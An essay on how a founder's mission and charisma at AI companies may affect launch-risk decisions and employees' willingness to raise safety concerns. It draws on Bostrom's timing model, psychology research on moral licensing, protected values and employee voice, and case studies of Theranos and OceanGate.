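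In this model, the acceptable risk of extinction depends mainly on how many years of life are promised. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan came true, the average person would have roughly 120 years left, and the limit would be about 67%, although Amodei doesn't draw this inference. Someone who accepts the model should therefore tolerate more risk after hearing a larger medical promise, even without new evidence about safety.

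The choice between launching now and never launching is crude, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research steadily lowers the risk. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people who would have benefited die before it happens. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include results for this tradeoff in which a year of life is worth 3% less for each year it lies in the future.

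| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 29.1 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years |
| 50% | Wait 7.5 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 90% | Wait 8.2 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years |

In the column for a starting risk of 20%, very slow safety research favors an immediate launch because waiting reduces the risk so little, and very fast research favors a short wait because the work is soon done. If that risk falls by a tenth each year, removing the 3% discount shortens the wait from 2.6 years to about eight months.

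Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the one-time risk of launching AGI with the background risks of waiting. Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could look like a rational gamble for humanity. He found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

Bostrom's advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build a system capable of superintelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years. He expects safety research to go fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends once a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a small number of months,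 shorter than many of the waits in his tables.

Whether an early or late pause is better depends on how quickly safety knowledge loses value and how much more productive later research is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models safety knowledge that loses value as systems become more capable. In one version, half of it survives each unit of progress. Early research protects more of the models developed along the way, but it has lost much of its value by the time the later ones arrive. Research done during a late pause is still current for those models, but it leaves the earlier ones unprotected, and the pause itself may be more hazardous.

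Bostrom also models safety tests, which help only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch after a bad result. If belief in the mission makes delay unthinkable, the company may gain nothing even from running every test.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom objects to the uncharacteristic "single-minded focus" on people alive today in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A reader commenting on Bostrom's paper pointed out that a patient chooses to have surgery, whereas in Bostrom's model a planner chooses for everyone. This seems right, and it matters more when the planner is a company. Bostrom replied in the online discussion that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct. The paper doesn't recommend any policy, and it lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work to less careful developers.

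Qualifications like these are easy to lose. Within days, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark presented the argument in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under a headline ending "so we should go for it", though the line below it mentioned that a pause at the very end might make sense (Clark, 2026).

### "A rival will do it anyway"

Economists can derive the rival argument from a simple race. Suppose a company gains 50 units by launching first and 10 by launching second, and has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 units in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. Launching first is worth −50 on average and launching second −90, so launching first is better by 40. The difference would still be 40 if the catastrophe destroyed a million units. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proves more generally that when all competitors bear a catastrophe equally, the size of the loss doesn't affect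 their decision about when to launch.

The result depends on the catastrophe being equally likely whichever company goes first. It also assumes that companies benefit from hurrying. The same paper reviews earlier work on research races, which found that firms may all hold back when the technology is risky enough and its value uncertain enough.

A founder who argues that a rival would cause 95% of the harm anyway should apply the same reasoning to the benefits, since the rival would presumably deliver much of the good as well. In the earlier example, discounting both by 95% leaves 100 units saved by waiting and only 7.5 units lost, so the company should wait. A founder cannot consistently claim both that rivals are certain to build the technology and that patients will die if this one company pauses.

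The founder can reply that launching first makes the world safer because the rivals are more reckless. That is a better argument, but it depends on the company being more careful than its rivals, and outsiders can check at least part of that claim against the company's conduct.

The conclusion also depends heavily on how much of the loss the rival would cause anyway, which nobody knows. In the example, launching is better only if that share exceeds 92.5%. A manager who wants to launch can easily say 95% when the evidence would equally support 80%. If two companies each make this calculation about the other, both launch, and each can cite the other's launch as proof that it was right. If they could trust each other to wait, neither could discount the loss, and each would again have to compare 2,000 with 150.

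### Moral licensing

People rarely decide by multiplying probabilities, and a noble mission could also loosen their standards without any calculation. One proposed mechanism is moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to do something questionable. At an AI company, an engineer who has spent a year on safety research might feel entitled to approve one untested feature.

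*Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to an experiment that Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published in 2001. Participants who had picked a Black applicant for one job were then more likely to recommend a White applicant for another. The first choice seemed to serve as a credential. Later researchers reported similar effects in charitable giving, green shopping and cheating.

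The evidence for moral licensing has since weakened. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken and colleagues, 2015) put the average effect at 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and got either 0.18 or slightly below zero, depending on the method. Donnelly and colleagues then repeated a random selection of the experiments online, with samples two and a half times the original size. Of the 25 findings they tested, 2 showed licensing and 18 showed no effect. The other 5 showed the opposite, as people who had done good went on to do more good.

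Licensing may still occur when other people are watching. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 standard deviations for people who knew someone was observing them and about zero for the rest. This would explain why the online replications mostly failed. It also suggests that licensing depends more on a good reputation with others than on a clear conscience. Colleagues might question a shortcut less if it came from someone known for caring about safety.

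Moral licensing is a weak basis for any claim about AI companies, because the evidence for it comes from experiments, usually with small choices and strangers. Ferguson and colleagues (2024) found reliable licensing only in experiments that measured later bad behavior, not a lack of good behavior. Some studies also suggest that good deeds involving real personal sacrifice make people more likely to keep behaving well, although Donnelly and colleagues say that researchers don't understand well when this happens. If those studies are right, an employee who gave up a better salary to work on safety might be less likely to cut corners.

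### Protected values

The delay rule also fails if people refuse to make the trade. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) studied values that people won't exchange for others, especially for money. They proposed that such values are rules about actions that largely disregard consequences. If so, people who hold them should care less about quantities and more about whether they take part personally. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues quote a stronger definition by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which a community treats a sacred value as having "infinite and transcendental significance". Tetlock's participants reacted with moral outrage when he proposed trading such values for money.

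A founder who describes a mission as salvation can turn it into a protected value, which people refuse to trade for anything else. If a safety manager then asks how many weeks of delay it would be worth to cut the accident risk by one percentage point, a colleague might hear an offer to let patients die. The colleague would find no answer acceptable, because they have put an infinite value on the benefit lost with each month of delay.

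But safety can also be a protected value, in which case it favors delay. In *Protected values and omission bias*, Ritov and Baron (1999) found in three experiments that people with protected values objected especially strongly to harmful acts, compared with harmful failures to act. Launching a dangerous product is an act, while holding back a useful one is an omission. People who hold safety as a protected value should also be unmoved by the argument that a rival will launch anyway, since a rule against doing harm yourself still applies even if someone else is about to do it.

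*Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports the reverse, that protected values went more often with a felt duty to act than with a ban on acting. Together, the experiments suggest that the form of the value matters. "We must never release something that could kill" and "we must save everyone we can" are both absolute, but they lead to different decisions about when to launch. An employee who holds both may deny that they conflict. In one set of experiments, people tended to feel that clashes between two protected values didn't happen in reality.

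Protected values also seem less rigid than the people who hold them claim. Participants said that amounts didn't matter, but fewer of them held to the value when the violation was small or unlikely. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* (Bartels and Medin, 2007) measured preferences in two ways. People with protected values were again indifferent to quantity under one method, but under the other they paid more attention to it than everyone else. A company might therefore get a better discussion by asking staff to compare specific delays and risks than by asking whether the mission is negotiable. These findings come from questionnaires and hypothetical choices, many of them about the environment, and don't show how people behave when a real product is due.

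### Unethical acts on the company's behalf

Employees can also undermine a release decision by distorting the information it is based on. A tester might leave a bad result out of a report, hoping to help the company reach patients sooner. Managers would then underestimate the probability of an accident and could launch too early even if they applied the delay rule correctly.

Umphress and Bingham (2011), in *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, define unethical pro-organizational behavior as unethical acts that employees intend to benefit their organization or its members. They suggest that employees who identify with the organization, so that its successes feel like their own, may overlook the moral side of their actions.

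The main test, *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010), came out a year before that theory paper appeared in print. In two field studies, the researchers expected employees who identified strongly with their employer to be more willing to act unethically on its behalf. BYU News' *Why employees do bad things for companies they love* reports that they surveyed hundreds of workers anonymously and were surprised to find that believing in the company's mission wasn't enough. The link appeared among employees who also felt strongly that they should repay good treatment. On this evidence, a founder's story would be riskier at a company that also treats its staff generously, as AI companies with very high pay arguably do.

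Later research did find a weak direct link. *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi, 2023) combined 31 samples with 8,861 participants and found a correlation of 0.188 between identification and unethical acts for the organization. Differences in identification therefore account for less than 4% of the differences in behavior. The correlation also can't show which causes which, since lying for a company may lead people to identify with it more.

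The leader's own conduct also seems to matter. *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees’ Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour* (Harun and Taib, 2026) combined 12 studies with 6,892 participants and found a moderate link between unethical leaders and unethical acts by their staff, with some signs of publication bias. The leaders in these studies were mostly abusive, exploitative or authoritarian, which doesn't describe every charismatic founder. But the paper also cites research in which inspiring leaders encouraged such acts by putting too much weight on the organization's goals and their own approval.

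Self-interest may be a stronger motive than devotion. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024) found that, across existing studies, unethical behavior meant to help an employer had an average correlation of 0.33 with traits and attitudes connected with self-interest, and 0.09 with those connected with helping the employer. These studies survey real employees, which makes them more relevant to companies than experiments with strangers, but they rely heavily on self-reports. At an AI company, self-interest could include protecting the value of one's shares.

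## Do charismatic leaders make people speak up less?

On average, employees who describe their leaders as charismatic also report speaking up more, contrary to what critics of charismatic founders would expect. But that average comes from weak studies, and it combines small suggestions with warnings about the leader's favorite project. Better-designed studies show that charisma can change how people behave, although they measured things like effort and facial expressions rather than dissent.

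### Charismatic speech and effort

Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues (2021), in *Just Words?*, ran an unusually well-controlled test of whether charisma has any effect. In November 2013, Birmingham Children's Hospital in England needed about 30,000 fundraising letters, and an employment agency hired temporary workers to stuff envelopes at home. The workers didn't know they were part of a study. At the end of a short training session, a professional actor gave each group a five-minute speech about why the work mattered.

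The researchers randomly assigned groups to hear either a standard speech or a charismatic one. The two speeches had similar content and equally strong moral conviction, but the charismatic one contained 44 charismatic tactics, such as metaphors and stories, in 48 sentences, compared with 16 in 41 sentences for the standard one. Other groups heard the standard speech and could earn a 12-pence bonus for every envelope beyond the first 220.

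The experiment had 106 workers. Those who heard the standard speech returned 231 envelopes on average. The charismatic speech raised this by 17%, to 271, and the bonus raised it to 278. The evidence that charisma had an effect is fairly solid but not overwhelming. If it had none, a gap this large between the two speeches would arise by chance about 4% of the time, or about 6% if workers in the same session influenced one another.

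The workers also had to find and remove letters with printing faults, so the experiment is slightly relevant to safety. Those who heard the charismatic speech passed 90% of the quality checks, compared with 86% for those who heard the standard speech, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The charismatic speech doesn't seem to have made anyone careless. But the researchers could inspect only three envelopes per worker, and the job gave the workers no reason to contradict the actor.

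Antonakis and colleagues then tried to reproduce the effect with students in Lausanne, Switzerland. The students played a game in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 points to keep or put into a common pool. Each point in the pool gave every player 0.4 points, so it returned 1.6 points to the group but left the contributor 0.6 points worse off. Before playing ten rounds, the students watched a video of an actor urging them to contribute.

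| Experiment | Students | Average contribution, plain speech | Average contribution, charismatic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching alone | 436 (including a group with no speech) | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| Watching alone, with contributions also funding a children's hospital | 300 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Watching together, with the same donations | 228 | 13.6 | 16.1 |

Only the difference in the last experiment, about 19%, was statistically significant. In that experiment, the students watched on one large television and weren't allowed to talk. The gap was small in the first round and grew because contributions fell more slowly after the charismatic speech. One theory is that people respond to charisma because they expect others to respond, but the students' guesses about each other's contributions didn't support this as the main explanation.

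This suggests that a founder's speech may have more influence at an all-staff meeting than when watched alone on a laptop. But the researchers ran the experiments at different times and didn't randomly assign students to watch alone or together. Charismatic wording may also have little effect in writing. In a separate study, the team added charismatic tactics to written messages between students, and contributions didn't change.

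Studies of real organizations cover more people but are worse at showing causes. *A meta-analytic review and future research agenda of charismatic leadership* (Banks, Engemann and colleagues, 2017) combined 76 studies of 36,031 people. Employees of more charismatic leaders got better ratings from supervisors for their main tasks and for citizenship behavior, meaning helpful conduct beyond the job description. Their groups and organizations also performed better. Researchers often count speaking up as citizenship behavior, but they also count helping colleagues, so these results are weak evidence about dissent.

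Charismatic leadership also seems more strongly linked to group performance than to individual performance. *A Meta-Analysis to Review Organizational Outcomes* gives a correlation of 0.49 for groups and 0.31 for individuals. This fits the Lausanne result, although a group's success may also make its leader look charismatic.

### The awestruck effect

In July 2008 the leadership researcher Jochen Menges heard Barack Obama speak in Berlin. Menges felt mesmerized, but the crowd around him seemed frozen. *The awestruck effect* (Menges, Kilduff and colleagues, 2015) later examined whether followers of charismatic leaders hide their emotions. Its three studies involved several hundred people at universities and companies in Germany and Switzerland, according to Cambridge Judge Business School, where Menges taught.

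TED's *The dark side of charisma* (2017) describes two of the studies. In one, students wrote about either a charismatic leader or a leader in general. A camera then recorded their faces as they watched a film clip of a couple reuniting or a couple losing a friend. Those who had written about a charismatic leader showed less emotion during both clips.

In the other study, students imagined that they had spent months on an important project and that senior managers had either welcomed it or dropped it. Some read a description of a charismatic boss that didn't use the word "charismatic". On a questionnaire, these students reported suppressing their emotions more than students with an uncharismatic boss did, whether the news was good or bad. Leaders who paid attention to each follower's needs tended instead to encourage people to show their feelings.

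Suppressing an emotion is different from withholding an objection. The students hid happiness as well as sadness, the film clips had nothing to do with the leader, and nobody had a criticism to withhold. An engineer could report a serious flaw without showing any emotion, or cheer at every company meeting without ever mentioning the flaw.

Menges and colleagues suggest that because hiding emotions takes mental effort, awestruck followers may have less attention left for judging what the leader says, and be "more likely to endorse such leaders with little scrutiny". They offered this as a possibility and didn't measure scrutiny. If they are right, charisma would make people less likely to notice problems in the first place. An engineer who doesn't notice the gap in the founder's argument has no concern to withhold, so a survey about silence wouldn't detect this effect.

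Menges recommends that leaders who want followers to contribute also spread their message in writing, because readers have enough distance to assess it critically. Altman and Amodei both do this, which is a point in their favor, but their employees also hear them speak.

*The Power and Peril of Awe in Leadership* (McGuire, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) divides awe-inspiring leaders into three types by how they see themselves. One type, "humanity-oriented", would fit a founder who claims to be acting for the whole species. The paper is conceptual, so it can't show how such a founder's followers behave.

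### What surveys of employees find

The best-known kind of study on this question asks employees about their leader and how often they speak up. Zhao and Wu, in *The Relationship Between Leadership Style and Employee Voice Behavior*, combined 158 such studies covering 54,983 people in total. They found a correlation of 0.396 between charismatic leadership and how much people speak up, which would account for about 16% of the variation in speaking up.

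This evidence against the claim that charisma silences people is weaker than it looks, because only four of the 158 studies, with 952 people in total, measured charismatic leadership. The true average correlation for charismatic leadership could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.56, and the four studies' results varied far more than chance would explain. Most of the samples in the full set also came from countries with collectivist cultures. In the 24 samples from individualist countries, the average correlation across all leadership styles was 0.345, compared with 0.415 elsewhere.

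There is much more evidence on transformational leadership, a broader category that combines charisma with coaching people individually and encouraging them to think problems through for themselves. Zhao and Wu found a correlation of 0.423 between transformational leadership and speaking up in 50 studies. But a manager who coaches people and encourages them to think for themselves will probably hear more ideas with or without charisma. Menges and colleagues found that charisma and individual attention had different effects on followers' emotions, so a single score for both could hide a harmful effect of charisma.

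It's also suspicious that so many styles get nearly the same result. Ethical, servant, charismatic, authentic, transformational and inclusive leadership all have correlations between 0.36 and 0.48. Employees may simply be reporting that they like their boss.

Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, tried to separate the effects of a manager's openness to ideas from those of transformational leadership. They surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts in a restaurant chain, and found that each was associated with employees speaking up more. They then followed 223 shift managers for ten months. After controlling for how much each person had spoken up before, they found that only openness still predicted speaking up. Psychological safety seemed to explain the link, since people who saw their manager as open also felt safer speaking up.

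These effects were small. Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* notes that leadership explained an extra 6% of the differences in voice in the larger survey and 2% in the follow-up. It also points out that, oddly, one of the graphs shows the predicted voice of poorer performers falling as transformational leadership rises. Detert and Burris didn't discuss this, and it may be noise. If it is real, an inspiring leader could hear candid views from strong performers and not notice that others are speaking up less.

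Speaking up and staying silent are partly separate behaviors. Across 168 samples with 63,134 employees, job features such as autonomy did much to explain who spoke up, while psychological safety did much to explain who stayed silent. A founder who gives people freedom and energy may therefore get more suggestions without making it any safer to report bad news.

### Silence about the founder's own project

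An employee can speak up more often and still not report the most important problems. Suppose she notices 20 problems a year, 18 of them routine and 2 with the company's main product. Under an uncharismatic manager, she reports 6 of the routine problems and 1 of the product problems. Under a charismatic founder, she is more eager to help and reports 12 routine problems, but neither of the product problems. Her total rises from 7 to 12, so a survey of how often employees speak up would show a large improvement, even though the company has become less safe.

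These numbers are invented, but the standard methods would miss this pattern if it existed. Some questionnaires distinguish promotive voice, which means suggesting improvements, from prohibitive voice, which means warning about problems. When a study reported several kinds of voice separately, Zhao and Wu averaged them. Even a separate figure for warnings wouldn't show whether people were warning about minor office problems or about the flagship model.

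There is some reason to expect people to avoid the founder's own work. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, interviewed staff at a large corporation and found that they held back even suggestions meant to help the company, because of beliefs about speaking up that they took for granted. Agility Visual lists five of these beliefs:

- People who helped create something will probably take offense if others suggest changing it.
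- You shouldn't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Raising a problem in front of your boss's superiors makes your boss look bad.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of the group without warning.
- Speaking up can damage your career.

At a founder-led company, the founder has usually shaped the main product, the strategy and the story about why both are needed. Someone who believes that criticism will offend the founder would find these the hardest subjects to raise. The belief that people need solid data or a solution before they speak up is a particular problem in AI safety, where a tester may suspect that a model will behave badly in conditions nobody has tried yet, but have no data and probably no solution.

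The evidence that such beliefs keep people quiet depends partly on whom researchers ask. In *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, most of the beliefs predicted how much employees said they spoke up, but the belief about embarrassing the boss in public did not. When supervisors reported how much employees spoke up, that belief was the only one that predicted it by itself. Supervisors can't count objections that employees raise elsewhere, and employees may overestimate how much they speak up.

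Who hears the objection also matters. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) argues that researchers need to track whether employees speak to superiors or peers, and whether those people are in their own unit. An engineer who complains to six teammates has spoken up by most definitions, but the founder may never hear about it.

Most employees at a large AI company report to someone other than the founder, which could make speaking up easier or harder. For *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Trevino (2010) interviewed 89 people at a high-tech multinational and found that leaders above the immediate boss also influenced how risky and how worthwhile employees thought it was to speak up. Employees with a friendly team leader may therefore still stay quiet if they expect the founder to react badly.

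*Speaking up, falling silent* (Einola, Hekkala and Nordbäck, 2026) is the closest study to an AI startup. It followed a newly established technology company for six years. People there were expected to speak candidly, and some did. But job roles divided largely by gender, and people in some roles fell silent as colleagues came to share beliefs about whose knowledge counted. The study wasn't about charisma and covers only one company, but it shows that open debate in one group is poor evidence that people in other groups feel free to speak.

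People who speak up without result may also leave. *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?* (McClean, Burris and Detert, 2013) studied 136 restaurants and found that the link between speaking up and staff turnover depended on whether managers were able and willing to make changes. If frustrated critics leave a company, a later survey of the remaining staff could make it look more harmonious than it was.

### When charisma becomes excessive

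Charisma may hurt a leader's performance even if nobody speaks up less. Vergauwe's dissertation, *Personality and leadership* (2017), includes the research in *The double-edged sword of leader charisma* (2018). Vergauwe measured charisma with a personality test that has scales called bold, mischievous, colorful and imaginative. At an aerospace company, 306 leaders took the test, and 4,345 of their superiors, peers and subordinates rated the leaders' effectiveness.

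Other people's ratings of the leaders rose with charisma up to about the 60th percentile of American working adults, then fell. The leaders' ratings of themselves kept rising, so the most charismatic leaders were the least likely to realize they had a problem. Vergauwe found a weaker version of the same pattern among 287 leaders from 23 countries, rated by 3,052 coworkers.

The second group also gave a likely reason. Coworkers thought that highly charismatic leaders did about the right amount of strategic work, such as long-term planning, but too little operational work, such as organizing tasks methodically. Safety depends heavily on operational work, such as checking that tests ran on the right version of a model and that someone fixed the problems they found. A leader focused on long-term plans may not ask whether anyone has done these checks.

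But Vergauwe's results don't support the idea that charismatic leaders shut people out. The coworkers also rated enabling behavior, which includes involving people in decisions. Vergauwe had predicted that charismatic leaders would do less of it, but found no significant link. This is probably the dissertation's most relevant result for a safety researcher, although the ratings measure whether leaders invite participation, not whether anyone uses that opportunity to disagree.

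According to the published article, calm, self-accepting leaders can be more charismatic before their effectiveness starts to fall. This is plausible, but the dissertation's tests of it either narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance or fell well short of it.

### How much of this survives criticism?

van Knippenberg and Sitkin (2013), in *A Critical Assessment of Charismatic—Transformational Leadership Research*, thought the field's problems were so serious that researchers should drop the concept and study more specific behaviors instead. One of their objections was the circularity of defining charisma by its effects. The most popular questionnaire, for example, scores leaders partly on whether they instill pride, respect and trust. People who trust their boss are presumably more willing to speak up, so a correlation between this score and voice is partly built in.

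They also objected that theories list several dimensions of charismatic leadership without explaining how these combine or what each one does. The questionnaires fail to separate the dimensions from each other or from other kinds of leadership. Scores on two supposedly different questionnaires correlated at 0.88, which suggests that the two measure almost the same thing.

Single-source surveys add another problem because an employee's mood can affect both her rating of the boss's charisma and her rating of her own willingness to speak up.

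| Work | Source of the charisma score | Source of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Antonakis and colleagues | Speeches with different numbers of tactics | Envelopes returned, points contributed |
| Menges and colleagues (two studies) | A leader whom students recalled or imagined | Filmed faces, students' answers |
| Vergauwe | The leader's own personality test | Coworkers' ratings |
| Detert and Burris (larger survey) | Employees' ratings of managers | The same employees' reports of their voice |
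| Zhao and Wu | Various leadership questionnaires | Various voice questionnaires |

The speech experiments are least open to these objections, because the researchers controlled the speech and counted what people did afterward. The awestruck experiments also varied the leader, but students who were asked to recall a charismatic leader decided for themselves what charisma meant, and may have picked leaders who were also powerful or frightening. Vergauwe avoids the single-source problem by using separate raters, but the data can't show that charisma caused the low ratings.

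Zhao and Wu's figure is the least reliable, but it is the only one that directly links charismatic leadership to voice. They didn't check whether the correlation was smaller when supervisors, rather than employees themselves, reported how much employees spoke up. Banks and colleagues have stronger evidence because they looked at outcomes such as supervisors' ratings, but those outcomes don't isolate dissent. Detert and Burris controlled for earlier voice in their follow-up, which makes their finding about openness more credible than most survey results.

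### What this predicts for a founder-led AI company

The best-supported prediction is that a charismatic founder will get more work and cooperation out of people, particularly when they listen as a group. That is dangerous only if they are working toward something unsafe. A team could put the extra effort into testing a model or into launching it a month early, and the envelope experiment gives no reason to expect one more than the other.

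Staff will probably speak freely about routine matters but less freely about the founder's central project. This prediction is less certain, since it rests on the beliefs that Detert and Edmondson found and none of these studies tested it directly. The founder's response to criticism should matter more than charisma. Founders who thank people for bad news and then act on it could have staff who are devoted and still disagree with them. This may be easier for founders who make danger part of their story.

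The samples differ greatly from the staff of an AI company. Participants stuffed envelopes, served food, played games for a few Swiss francs or managed aerospace staff. None had to decide whether to tell a famous founder that a product might kill people. Detert and Burris thought their effects might be unusually small because restaurant workers can easily take their skills to "the store down the street". Leading AI researchers can also find another job quickly, but they may lose valuable shares if they leave, and few other companies do the same work.

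An AI company could test the main prediction with an inexpensive experiment. It could plant a known flaw in a harmless internal version of its flagship model and have the founder speak to a randomly chosen half of the review teams. It could then count how many teams in each half reported the flaw to someone who could stop the release.

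## What happened to internal warnings at Theranos, OceanGate and SpaceX?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like that, so the most detailed evidence on how founder-led companies treat warnings comes from companies where people got hurt. Theranos sold blood tests, OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, and SpaceX builds rockets and satellites. Each had a founder with a grand story. Employees at all three spoke up about hazards, so we can learn more from these cases about how leaders respond to warnings than about why people stay silent.

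### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at 19, after dropping out of Stanford. She promised a small machine that could run hundreds of tests on a drop of blood from a fingertip, making testing so easy that people would learn about diseases in time to treat them. She often told audiences about a beloved uncle who had died after a late diagnosis. *Despotic Leadership and Ideological Manipulation at Theranos* (Tourish and Willmott, 2023) calls this story far-fetched. Investors put in more than $700 million. Holmes kept 99.7% of the voting shares, and her board included two former US secretaries of state but hardly anyone who knew about blood testing.

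Theranos's Edison device never did what Elizabeth Holmes, the company's founder, promised. Theranos developed 300 tests for small blood samples, but the Edison ran only 12 of them, according to *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), the appeals court's opinion in her fraud case. The company ran its other tests on machines from other manufacturers and hid this from investors.

In September 2013, Theranos was about to start testing customers of the pharmacy chain Walgreens, though it had not validated a single test for patients on any version of its device. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), which draws on trial testimony, describes scientists resigning because they thought the devices were too unreliable for real patients. Holmes responded to their concerns by saying that she had a promise to keep to the customer and little choice but to launch.

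Adam Rosendorff, who directed the laboratory until November 2014, later took his doubts to Holmes and to Sunny Balwani, the company's president and her romantic partner. He concluded that they cared "more about PR and fundraising than about patient care". Erika Cheung, a recent college graduate, ran the quality checks, which test whether the device gives the right answer for a sample with a known value. She estimated that about one in four failed. Her colleague Tyler Shultz, whose grandfather George Shultz sat on the board, raised similar concerns directly with Holmes.

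Holmes and Balwani dismissed these concerns or blamed something other than the device. They also fired people they considered disloyal, whom the remaining staff called "the disappeared". As early as 2006, Theranos fired its chief financial officer for asking how reliable the equipment was. After Holmes learned in 2015 that John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* was investigating the company, she threatened Rosendorff, Cheung and Shultz with lawsuits. Private investigators working for Theranos followed Cheung and Shultz, and Shultz ran up $400,000 in legal bills. Holmes admitted at her trial that she had been "aggressive" and said she regretted it.

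Theranos stopped using the Edison by July 2015, more than a year after Cheung and Shultz had reported its failures. By then it had told a woman with a healthy pregnancy that she was about to miscarry, and had wrongly told another patient that she had HIV. Federal inspectors later found that the laboratory's practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Holmes conceded in court that the inspectors' report vindicated what Cheung and Shultz had told her. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the patient charges, and a separate jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both groups. The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155. The appeals court upheld both convictions in February 2025, and again that December in Nguyen's amended opinion, *United States of America v. Elizabeth A. Holmes* (2025).

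At a staff meeting she called in 2014, after a run of resignations and dismissals, Holmes announced that she was building a religion and that anyone who didn't believe in it should leave. This is the best evidence that the promise affected how Theranos treated dissent. Cheung said she "fell in love with the vision" when she joined, but belief seems to have depended on people's jobs. Shultz recalled that Holmes was "a goddess" in the carpeted offices, while in the tiled laboratories nothing worked. MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict this difference, since the laboratory staff had seen the failed tests.

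Tourish and Willmott point out that a company full of believers wouldn't have needed so much surveillance. Theranos had security cameras everywhere, and Balwani checked each day when people arrived and left. On this evidence, fear probably kept more people quiet than belief did. Money also explains the launch fairly well, even without belief in the mission. Walgreens had made its next payment conditional on the launch, and two months later Theranos had about $15 million left and was spending up to $2 million a week.

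Tourish and Willmott call the way Theranos combined an inspiring ideal with coercion "hegemonic totalism". They did no interviews and worked from published sources, mainly Carreyrou's book. They started with categories such as despotism and surveillance and added others as they read. The consistency of the accounts impressed them, but several rely on the same few whistleblowers. They also describe Theranos as an extreme case and suggest that milder versions are widespread, which one extreme case can't show. The trial evidence is stronger because witnesses gave it under oath and defense lawyers could challenge it. Holmes's lawyers questioned Rosendorff for four days.

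### OceanGate

Stockton Rush co-founded OceanGate in 2009 to open the deep ocean to ordinary people, though a seat cost up to $250,000. He told an interviewer that humanity's future lay underwater, not on Mars. The Daily Herald's *NTSB* reports that the company promoted its submersible, the Titan, as a breakthrough because the central part of its hull was carbon fiber, which is cheaper than the titanium in other submersibles.

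Rush openly argued that safety rules held back innovation. In 2019 he told *Smithsonian* magazine that regulation had made commercial submersibles "obscenely safe" but had also kept the industry from innovating or growing. In 2022 he told the CBS journalist David Pogue that at some point safety is "pure waste". Rules written for metal hulls do make it hard to try a new material, and an industry without accidents may be spending more on safety than its customers want. But someone who rejects the usual checks needs another way to tell if the new material is failing. Rush relied on acoustic sensors that monitored the hull during dives.

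In January 2018, David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the Titan submersible and wrote a critical report. Among other things, he objected that nobody had scanned the hull for hidden flaws, and that the viewport's maker would certify it only to 1,300 meters, about a third of the depth of the Titanic. OceanGate fired him. Washington Examiner's *Coast Guard Titan submersible investigation finds 'glaring disparities' in safety protocols* describes Lochridge as the company's most experienced expert and adds that OceanGate threatened him with retaliation. He complained to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and OceanGate sued him. He eventually settled and dropped the complaint.

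Tony Nissen, OceanGate's former engineering director, testified in 2024 that he had refused to pilot the Titan. He said he lost his job in 2019 after he wouldn't let the submersible go to the Titanic. But OceanGate did act on at least one sign of trouble, replacing the hull after a crack appeared in it that year.

At the end of dive 80, in 2022, people heard very loud noises from the second hull. *NTSB Report on the Titan Loss* (Ladkin, 2025), a safety engineer's summary of the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains that these were clear signs of delamination, in which the layers of carbon fiber separate. The sensors had recorded the damage, but the company didn't understand the data and kept diving. On dive 88, in June 2023, the Titan imploded, killing Rush and his four passengers.

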